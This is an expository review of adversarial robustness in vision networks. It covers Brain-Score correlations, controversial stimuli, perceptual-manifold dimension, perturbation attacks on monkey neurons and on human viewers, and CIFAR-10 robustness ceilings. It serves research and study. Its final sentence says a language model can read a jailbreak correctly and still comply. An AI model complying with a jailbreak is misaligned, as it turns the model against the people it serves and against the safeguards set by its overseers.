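Vision-language models have improved a great deal since LLaVA-1.5, but they still misread ordinary pictures even without an attacker. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, or what color the third letter of each word in a neon sign is.

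The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the five models' average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across variants and repeated tries. The weakest models did far worse. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

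These figures somewhat understate how reliable models would be on randomly selected easy questions, because each group started from a question that at least one of five recent models had got wrong. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people.

Neither benchmark measures robustness to attack. But if a model sometimes miscounts mugs in an unaltered photograph, a wrong answer is weak evidence of tampering. The errors also involve the kind of detail that strong blur and some robust encoders remove.

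## Human likeness and robustness compared across many models

Unlike experiments on one defense at a time, surveys of existing models can show whether humanlike models tend to be more robust in general, because the surveyed models differ in human likeness for many reasons. Hoak and colleagues conducted one such survey and published a workshop version in January 2026.

### The Brain-Score survey

Brain-Score is a public library of benchmarks for comparing vision models with people and animals. Hoak and colleagues used 105 of them, in three groups. Neural benchmarks measure how well a model's internal responses match recordings from visual areas such as V1, V4 and IT. Behavioral benchmarks measure whether a model succeeds and fails on the same pictures as people. Engineering benchmarks mostly measure accuracy on ordinary and distorted pictures, so a high score on them doesn't necessarily mean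 a model works like a person.

Brain-Score has results for 434 models, of which 240 were available to test. The researchers removed those that could not classify ImageNet pictures or that AutoAttack could not test properly, including all seven VOneNets, leaving 144. For each group of benchmarks, they averaged each model's scores and calculated how much of the variation in robust accuracy these averages explained.

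| Benchmarks averaged | Explained at 0.25/255 | Explained at 0.5/255 | Explained at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioral | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

These percentages are squared correlations, so 9.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, none of the three averages had a statistically significant relationship with robustness. The usual budget for ImageNet is 4/255, at which a survey of these models would mostly separate the adversarially trained ones from the rest.

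Engineering scores may predict robustness best at the smallest budget because clean accuracy still makes a large difference when the attack is very weak. A model has to classify the unaltered picture correctly before it can get credit under attack. Clean accuracy could also contribute to the neural and behavioral correlations, since the fits don't correct for it.

In an earlier, smaller version of the survey, which covered 118 models, Hoak and colleagues found somewhat stronger relationships for all three kinds of score. Neural scores explained up to 13% of the variation, behavioral scores 7.1% and engineering scores 27%.

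### Which benchmarks go with robustness

An average can hide individual benchmarks that matter, so Hoak and colleagues also correlated the score on each one with robust accuracy. They found positive and negative correlations in every group of benchmarks. At the smaller budgets, the strongest neural correlations were with V4 and IT. At 1/255, the strongest positive correlation was with a benchmark that uses recordings of V2 responses to texture images. Many behavioral benchmarks had negative correlations at the two larger budgets, so models that behaved more like people on those tests tended to be less robust.

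Among the neural benchmarks, those based on fMRI typically correlated most negatively with robustness. This seems to conflict with the brain-guidance experiments of Shao and colleagues, who made networks more robust by training them to match fMRI responses. Both results can be true because the survey compares models that differ in many ways at once, while the guidance experiments deliberately change one kind of network.

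The survey's benchmarks don't show that robust models rely on texture, although the earlier version concluded that robustness goes with a "preference for texture information over shape". The engineering benchmarks behind this conclusion use cue-conflict images, whose shape and texture suggest different objects, and a higher score means more shape answers. The neural benchmarks measure how well a model predicts the brain's responses to texture images, which it can do well without using texture to name objects.

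The workshop version gives the direction more clearly. More robust models tended to process texture more as the brain does and to name objects by shape more often. People have more trouble than networks recognizing silhouettes whose shape has been distorted. At the smallest budget, models that shared this difficulty were more robust, which suggests that networks able to recognize an object without its overall shape tend to be less robust.

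None of these relationships is very strong. The scale on the survey's chart of correlations runs from −0.4 to 0.4, and a correlation of 0.4 explains only 16% of the variation. The researchers calculated 315 correlations, one for each benchmark at each budget. About 16 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if the tests were independent, though the strongest are probably not due to chance.

### Training method as a hidden cause

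Adversarial training could produce much of this pattern, because it raises both shape bias and robustness. Suppose a survey includes 90 ordinary networks with a shape bias near 25% and almost no robustness, and 10 adversarially trained networks with a shape bias near 65% and high robustness. The two properties will correlate strongly across all 100 networks even if shape bias makes no difference to robustness within either group.

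The Brain-Score models are a mixture of this kind. Judging by their names, around a dozen of the 118 in the earlier version were trained with adversarial examples. Many of the others are closely related, including nine numbered versions of a network called ReAlnet. Related models tend to have similar scores, so the 144 models provide less evidence than 144 independent ones would.

Hoak and colleagues also mapped the models, placing those with similar benchmark scores near each other. The robust models formed a tight cluster, while the others were scattered. They conclude that a particular kind of alignment leads to robustness and that engineers could train for it. But the robust models would also cluster if most of them had been trained in the same way. Repeating the analysis without the adversarially trained models would help separate these explanations.

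Gavrikov and Keuper compared their 48 ResNet-50 models, which differ only in training. Besides shape bias, they measured how much accuracy each network kept on pictures reduced to low or high frequencies, and which frequency band it needed to recognize objects. Many correlations reported in earlier studies disappeared when every network had the same design. Others held only for adversarially trained networks or only for the rest. No single measure predicted how well a network would perform on new photographs, corrupted images, sketches and attacks. Networks that relied more on high frequencies tended to generalize better, although this preference is less humanlike.

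Accuracy under attack was also unrelated to performance on most of the other tests, so a measure of human likeness that predicts how well a model handles drawings or bad weather may not predict how well it resists attacks.

### Images that divide robust classifiers

Conversely, robustness might also make a network more humanlike. Reznik and colleagues tested this in November 2026 using controversial stimuli, which are images made so that two models confidently disagree about them. If people consistently give one of the two answers, at least one of the models must differ from them.

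The researchers used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, with accuracies between 42% and 62% under AutoAttack at 4/255. For each image they picked two of the classifiers and two different categories, such as "lion" and "container ship". They then searched for an image x that maximized:

log P₁(lion | x) + log P₂(container ship | x)

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities from the two classifiers. The sum is high only when the first classifier assigns a high probability to "lion" and the second assigns a high probability to "container ship."

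In earlier experiments of this type, Golan and colleagues (2020) adjusted the pixels directly. When both models were robust, people often couldn't recognize anything in the resulting images. Reznik and colleagues instead adjusted the inputs to BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, so that every picture contained something like an object. Their search method used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it.

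They made 1,008 images, three for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered category pairs. Sixty people each saw 168 of the images and chose between the two categories, so ten people judged each image. The table shows how well different predictors matched an individual person's choice, where guessing would score 50%.

| Predictor | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Made to divide it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
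| Majority of the other people | The same | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers | Made with two of the other classifiers | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust classifiers, on average | All | 67.3% |
| Another person | All | 81.3% |

The agreement in the first row was no better on images that all ten people put in the same category, where the four classifiers agreed with people between 45.3% and 54.5% of the time. A more sensitive measure, which included the confidence of both people and classifiers, showed a weak match for the two convolutional networks and no significant match for the transformers.

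However, the test's design explains part of the result. The two classifiers give opposite answers on every image, so each person agrees with exactly one of them. The average for the four classifiers must therefore be 50%, however humanlike they are. Reznik and colleagues showed by simulation that a classifier that really matched people would have scored about 86%, so any one of the four could have scored well above chance. But the other three would then have averaged 38%. The first row shows that none of the four was clearly more humanlike than the others.

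The existence of such images is more informative. For each pair of classifiers and each pair of categories, the search found images that people usually agreed on and that one classifier got wrong.

The 17 further classifiers played no part in making the images, so their results don't have this built-in average. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. After subtracting the 50% expected from guessing, the classifiers' agreement was a little over half that of people. The gap would probably be smaller on randomly chosen pictures. The researchers selected these images because strong robust classifiers disagreed about them, and the images are likely to be difficult for similarly trained classifiers too.

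Among the 17 classifiers, the more robust ones were not significantly more humanlike. This makes sense because adversarial training specifies the right answer only for images within a small distance of a training photograph. An image halfway between a lion and a ship is far outside that range, so the training doesn't directly specify where the boundary between the two should be.

The experiment included no ordinary classifiers, so it can't show whether adversarial training moved these networks closer to people or further away. Golan and colleagues did compare ordinary and adversarially trained networks, using handwritten digits and tiny photographs. When the two disagreed, people tended to side with the adversarially trained network. Robustness may therefore bring a network closer to human judgment but still leave a large gap.

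### Comparison with monkey visual cortex

The 2025 study *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compared robust networks with brain recordings and found no such improvement. Its measure is based on how strongly an observer leans toward one category or another for each picture.

To compare responses to cats and dogs, for example, the researchers find the direction in a network's internal responses that best separates cat pictures from dog pictures. A picture's position along that direction is its decision variable. A typical cat is near one end, and a cat that looks rather like a dog is near the middle. They do the same with the activity of a monkey's neurons, then correlate the two sets of positions. A high correlation means that the cats positioned closest to the dogs in the network's responses tend to be the same ones as in the monkey's.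 The measure ignores any part of the responses that doesn't help to separate the categories.

Recordings are noisy, which lowers the correlation even between identical observers. The researchers therefore split each observer's neurons or units into two halves and calculated:

corrected correlation = correlation between observers / correlation between halves of the same observer

If two observers correlate at 0.40 and the halves of each correlate at 0.80, the corrected figure is 0.50.

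The data came from two macaques that viewed 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories. The recordings covered 100 neurons in each animal, in areas V4 and IT. The table shows the average corrected correlations.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 ordinary ImageNet networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| Nine adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
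| 13 networks trained on larger datasets with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarially trained networks were no closer to the monkeys than ordinary ones, but they were very similar to each other, which fits the tight cluster of robust models in the Brain-Score survey. Adversarial training seems to lead networks of different designs to a shared way of sorting pictures that differs from the monkeys'. Among the ordinary networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy matched the monkeys less well, with a correlation of −0.70.

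Two animals with 100 neurons each are a small sample, and the objects in the pictures may mean less to a monkey than to a person. The choice of measure also matters. The Brain-Score survey found that models more robust to small adversarial perturbations matched V4 and IT somewhat better. Many of its neural benchmarks test whether a weighted sum of a model's features can predict each neuron's activity. A network could score well because its features contain the right information, even if it uses other information to tell a cat from a dog.

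### A humanlike property that adversarial training does produce

Adversarial training does make some aspects of a network's processing more humanlike, including how it processes video. As a scene changes from frame to frame, its pixel values follow a very crooked path. Hénaff and colleagues showed in 2019 that human perception represents the same sequence along a straighter path, which might make it easier to predict what comes next.

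Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, looked for this straightening in neural networks. They treated the change in a network's internal response from each frame to the next as a direction and calculated the average angle between successive directions. The angle is zero if the responses follow a perfectly straight path.

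In every ordinary image classifier whose layers were plotted, the final path was more crooked than the path of the raw pixels. Adversarially trained classifiers always had straighter paths than their ordinary counterparts, and most had straighter paths than the pixels. Among networks trained with a limit on the largest change, higher limits gave straighter paths. Networks designed to resist corruption didn't show this straightening, so it isn't a result of robustness in general.

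Front ends modeled on early biological vision straightened the path in the first layers, but later layers didn't always keep it straight. Adversarial training, which isn't modeled on biology, produced this humanlike straightness more reliably. Its effect depended on the task, and networks adversarially trained to outline objects did not show the same benefit. A straight path is less useful for outlining objects because the correct output changes with every frame.

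A robust network can therefore follow a video in a more humanlike way and still place the boundary between lions and ships differently from humans. A single score for human likeness would not show that the network is closer to humans on one task than on the other.

### How large is a network's idea of a cat?

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples exist because networks assign vastly more images to a category such as "cat" than people do, and that no network can be fully robust until this changes.

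One study defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% probability. To sample it for "cat", the researchers start with an image of random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the probability of "cat", until it passes 90%. With an ordinary network, the result still looks like noise.

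They then measure how many dimensions the samples fill. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so a set of pictures could vary in up to 3,072 independent directions. The eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix, written λ, give the amount of variation along each direction. The participation ratio combines them into an effective number of dimensions:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

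If all three eigenvalues are 4, the ratio is 12² / 48 = 3, because the samples vary equally in all three directions. If the eigenvalues are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is 12² / 102 ≈ 1.4, because most of the variation is in one direction.

| Set of images, for one class | Pixel values | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
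| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 |

A second measure, based on the distances between neighboring samples, gave about 20 dimensions for CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the ordinary network. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. With ten distinguishable steps along each direction, a 10-dimensional set would contain 10¹⁰ images and a 3,060-dimensional set would contain 10³⁰⁶⁰.

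CLIP has no fixed classes, so the researchers searched for images that CLIP scored as a close match to a written description. They required a score of 0.6, although real photographs usually score only about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat". As a control, they replaced the description with a meaningless string of letters. The images found for this string looked like noise and filled about as many dimensions as those for "a photo of a bedroom". The enormous size of these sets therefore shows how easily a search can raise CLIP's score for any text, and has little to do with what CLIP has learned about bedrooms.

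### From dimension to vulnerability

A set that fills nearly every dimension comes close to every point, much as a sheet of paper crumpled into a box comes closer to most points in the box than a straight wire does. Salvatore and colleagues made this precise with a toy model in which the class is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space with D. If the ellipsoid is large enough, the average squared distance from a random image to it is:

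squared distance ≈ (D − d) / 6

The ellipsoid can match the random image along its own d directions, so only the other D − d directions add to the squared distance, by 1/6 each on average. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance would be about 510 for a 10-dimensional class and about 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. The full formula has another term for ellipsoids of limited size. In the researchers' simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50.

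The toy model gets the direction of the effect right but not its scale. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves the image by a squared distance of only 3. Even the closest ellipsoids in the simulation were about 17 times too far away for such an attack to reach.

Real networks followed the predicted trend. Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracy from 0% to over 70%, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional manifolds, and a search starting from random noise had to move further to reach them. The squared distance was near zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds and about 600 for the lowest. Searches that started from photographs gave slightly smaller distances but a similar ranking. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

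In one of the most robust networks, a few samples looked like the right animal. These samples, of a horse, a dog and a deer, came from the manifolds with the lowest participation ratios in that network (140, 133 and 80, respectively). This is the best evidence that lower dimension goes with more humanlike perception.

### Testing the argument

The comparison with people is inexact because nobody measured a human perceptual manifold. The figures of 10 and 20 describe photographs from a dataset. People also recognize cats in drawings, silhouettes and very noisy pictures, which are not in the dataset but should count as part of the human manifold under the definition used for networks.

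To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose the photographs have a participation ratio of 10 and random noise is added to them, spread evenly over all 3,072 directions. If the noise has as much total variance as the photographs, the ratio rises to about 40. If it has five times as much, the ratio rises to about 320, higher than in the most robust networks. People can often recognize an object through heavy noise, so the human figure could be well above 10, depending on how much noise they tolerate. But people do not see a cat in pure noise, so the figure would probably still be far below 3,060.

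The sampling method also affects the estimated participation ratio. Each search starts from random noise, and an ordinary network needs only a tiny change to become confident, so the samples are almost identical to the noise they started from. A million images of unaltered random noise, the number of samples in the CIFAR-10 analysis, would give an estimate of about 3,063. The figure of 3,060 therefore mostly reflects the finding that almost any noise image is a small step away from "cat", so dimension and distance are not independent tests of the theory.

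The 90% confidence threshold also complicates the comparison. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident about photographs they classify correctly, while the robust ones are typically 60% to 70% confident. An image must therefore be much more extreme to reach 90% on a robust network, which could make that network's manifold look smaller and more distant. Setting each network's threshold according to its usual confidence could test this.

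Even if the measurements are right, the link between dimension and robustness is a correlation across networks. Nearly all the robust networks learned from adversarial examples, and that training could separately lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy. The relationship also isn't strict. One network in the study had 43% robust accuracy, although the participation ratios of its classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. A network can evidently become much more robust while its manifolds remain hundreds of times larger than the set of photographs.

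Lower dimension doesn't guarantee that the remaining directions are humanlike. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in each network's samples with those in real photographs. In the most robust networks, the two sets overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance.

An earlier study by two of the same three researchers and other colleagues seems to reach the opposite conclusion. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) also estimated the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. The researchers took a training image from a different class and searched for a way into the set by changing the image only along a few randomly chosen directions. The fewer directions needed to reach the set, the higher its dimension must be. In three-dimensional space, for instance, a random line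 will usually hit a large flat surface but miss a wire.

For an accurate CIFAR-10 network, every class had more than 3,000 dimensions by this measure, which agrees with the later result for ordinary networks. But across many networks, Fort and colleagues found that the more accurate ones, and those more robust to corrupted images, had higher-dimensional classes. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because resisting corruption differs from resisting attack, and they measure dimension differently. The participation ratio depends on how varied the sampled images are, while the older method depends on how easily a restricted search can reach the class. Still, low dimension is hard to treat as a general requirement for good perception, because the sign of the relationship depends on the measure and the kind of robustness.

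None of the 18 networks in the 2026 study had been trained specifically to have low-dimensional manifolds. Training a network that way without adversarial examples, then attacking it at 8/255, would show whether lowering the dimension makes a network robust or whether something else both lowers the dimension and makes the network robust.

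## How far human perception itself can be fooled

The methods in the earlier sections copy human or animal vision because it seems hard to fool. A defense that fully matched human vision would be exactly as robust as a person, so its value depends on how robust people are. Researchers have tested this by attacking the visual neurons of monkeys and by showing adversarial examples to people.

Several of these experiments limit the combined size of the changes to a picture instead of the largest change to any pixel value:

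combined size = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …)

Each δ is the change to one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a picture 224 pixels wide, changing every value by 4/255, the usual ImageNet limit, gives a combined size of about 6.1. An attacker limited only in combined size can also make large changes in a few important places.

### Attacking a monkey's neurons

An attacker can't compute gradients through a living brain. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, got around this by attacking a model of the neurons and improving the model every day:

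1. They took an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and added an output layer to predict the activity at 21 recording sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex (IT).
2. For each site, they used PGD on the model to find small changes to photographs that should raise or lower the site's activity as much as possible.
3. They showed the monkey the original and altered photographs for 100 milliseconds each and counted how often the neurons fired.
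4. They retrained the model on these recordings and started again with new photographs.

The recordings took six days. At the smallest budget, the perturbations changed the neurons' responses 2.7 times as much on the last day as on the second.

To compare neurons with the units of a network, the researchers divided the change in each one's response by the amount its response normally varies from picture to picture. Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons. Units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The comparison probably understates the neurons' sensitivity, because the researchers attacked the networks with exact gradients but attacked the neurons only through an imperfect model.

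Very small changes to a picture were enough to alter how strongly neurons responded to it. At a combined size of 1, people who saw the original and altered pictures one after the other could tell whether they differed only 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At an average size of 4.0, a picture from the category a neural site responded to least, such as a dog, produced as strong a response as the category it responded to most. At 10, the altered pictures made the neurons fire about 310 times a second, compared with 216 for the categories they responded to most.

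The data come from few sites and cover single neurons rather than decisions about what a picture shows. They still weaken the case for training networks on neural recordings, because copying these neurons one by one might protect a network no better than adversarial training already does.

### How perception could be sturdier than its neurons

Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why monkeys and people still seem to see so reliably. Perception may be less robust than it seems, or the brain may correct the errors by combining signals from many neurons, either within IT or in a later area.

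Combining the activity of many neurons helps if an attacker can change only a few of them at a time. If a later brain area averaged the activity of 1,000 neurons, a large change in one would hardly affect the result. But many small shifts in the same direction can still add up, as they do in an attack on an artificial neural network, so averaging is not enough by itself. The brain would also need to make such coordinated shifts difficult to produce, or ignore the kinds that are easy to produce.

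There is some evidence that certain changes in inferior temporal (IT) cortex activity don't affect perception. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to control groups of about ten IT sites at once in three monkeys. They chose a pattern, such as raising the activity of five sites and leaving the others unchanged, and designed a perturbation for each picture to produce it. The intended change averaged 2.7 standard deviations of the sites' normal activity, about 2.6 times as large as the unintended changes.

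The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals to the researchers, who suggest that many different states of the inferior temporal cortex (IT) may produce a similar percept. If so, a perturbation could greatly change the activity of IT neurons without changing what the animal sees. But the experiment didn't measure perception, and its results from ten sites may not hold for all of IT, which contains about ten million neurons.

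### Experiments on people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. The perturbation budget was 32/255, large enough for people to notice. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds. A rapid series of high-contrast patterns then interrupted further processing, and participants chose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

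People made more mistakes on adversarially perturbed pictures than on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which appears to analyze the same data, puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for a picture of an airplane, and they chose the one the attacker intended more often than chance.

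Elsayed and colleagues report that the pictures generally didn't fool people who had unlimited time. They suggest this may be partly because the brain's feedback connections need time to act. Veerabadran and colleagues did find a small effect without a time limit, with error rates of 13.5% for the attacked pictures and 8.9% for the upside-down control. A perturbation this large may simply hide useful details.

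Veerabadran and colleagues also ran experiments with smaller perturbations, from 2/255 to 16/255, and no time limit. About 390 people took part in each experiment. They saw two altered versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like a given category. In one experiment the category was unrelated to the picture. For example, people might be asked which of two versions of an omelet picture looked more like a cat.

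When forced to choose between two versions of a picture, people picked the one the networks favored slightly more often than chance. With perturbations limited to 2/255, they did so on 52% of trials in the omelet-style experiment, while a network not used to design the perturbations did so on 85.3%. The effect grew as the limit was raised, but even at 16/255 people made few mistakes when asked to name a single altered picture.

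Effects like this need careful controls. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers examined earlier claims that people can guess how a network will label an adversarial image. They found that agreement between people and the network depended heavily on which images and answers people were offered, and fell to near chance when they controlled for such factors. In the omelet experiment, people answered different questions about the same pair of pictures, which guards against some of these problems. Their choices changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the clearer or less distorted version.

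### When the percept itself changes

Perturbations designed on adversarially trained networks have a much larger effect. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) allowed perturbations with a combined size of up to 30, or about 20/255 if spread evenly. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no pattern afterward to interrupt processing, and chose among nine animal categories.

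At the largest size in this range, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds gave similar results. Perturbations of the same size designed on an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, and mixing in a real picture from the target category also had almost no effect.

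| Experiment | Largest combined size | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues, 32/255 | 48.7 | 63–71 ms | 4 to 9 points more errors |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, 2/255 | 3.5 | Unlimited | 52% chose the favored picture (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues, ordinary network | 30 | 200 ms | Almost none |
| Gaziv and colleagues, adversarially trained network | 30 | 200 ms | About 90% no longer named the original category |

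The size of a perturbation therefore matters less than the network used to design it. Adversarial training seems to leave a network with weaknesses that people partly share, though these networks still classify many images differently than people do.

In the same experiment, perturbations had to be about twice as large to make people err as often as an adversarially trained ResNet-50. This suggests roughly how much a fully humanlike defense would gain, which would be useful but far from immunity. The twofold difference may also overstate human robustness, because the researchers designed the attacks on a network of the same type as the one they compared with people. An attack designed on a better model of human vision might fool people with a smaller perturbation.

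People who answer "dog" may not be wrong, either. If an attack has added a recognizable dog to a picture of a frog, "dog" is a reasonable answer, and the original label may no longer be right.

### A ceiling near 90% on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how often adversarial images fool people at the standard CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 8/255. AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labeled these attacked images and got about 64% right on average. If people correctly labeled all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%.

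The researchers judged 727 of the attacked images, or 7.3% of the test set, invalid, meaning they no longer showed their labeled class. In 39% of these, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. In the others, the object had become unrecognizable. Some of the remaining human errors were probably unrelated to the attack, because the raters also mislabeled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of these tiny images.

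The human figure is an estimate from three raters who never saw the images the network got right, so the true figure could be lower. The attacks also targeted the network, and attacks designed to fool people might succeed more often.

The scaling laws for adversarial training level off at about the same accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images. One of their formulas for the loss under attack is:

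loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the researchers fitted the other values to their results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero, leaving only E. Poorer synthetic images raise both B and E. Even with perfect images, E corresponds to an accuracy of around 90%.

The match between the two figures is suggestive, but they may have different causes. The best network scored about 74%, so the curve extends far beyond the data. The curve could also level off because of limits in the training method or the one network design the researchers used, rather than because some images are invalid.

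Current models remain well below the ceiling. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) gave Bartoldson and colleagues' network a new final step that compares an image's features with typical features for each class. This raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4%. The new step masks gradients, and although Wang designed an attack to get around this, a better attack might lower the score.

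Invalid images explain only a small part of the gap. People could still recognize 1,902 (72%) of the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the original network. Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

### Why a pixel budget is an imperfect measure

Researchers use a pixel budget as a stand-in for "invisible to people" because it is easy to calculate. The CIFAR-10 results show that some changes within the budget alter what people see. A perfectly humanlike network would therefore score about 90% on this test. To score 100%, a network would have to keep labeling a picture "horse" even after most people saw something else.

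The budget also excludes changes that people would hardly notice. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left can change many values near sharp edges by far more than 8/255, but the picture looks the same. High robust accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network resists every change people can't see.

Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from the benchmark and designing attacks that keep the original object recognizable. A fixed list of invalid images might not work for long, because attacks on more robust networks tend to produce changes that are meaningful to people and so could create new invalid images. It is also unknown how often attacks create invalid images at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. That budget allows a combined size of 6.1, a fifth of the largest in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, so invalid images may be much rarer there.

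### Illusions and persuasion

People also make perceptual mistakes that don't depend on small changes to pixels. In some optical illusions, two lines of equal length look different even to someone who has measured them. A network that copied human vision completely would presumably copy these errors too, and an attacker could exploit them.

Accurate perception doesn't protect people from persuasion. Someone can read every word of a fraudulent email correctly and still send the money, just as a language model can read a jailbreak correctly and still comply.
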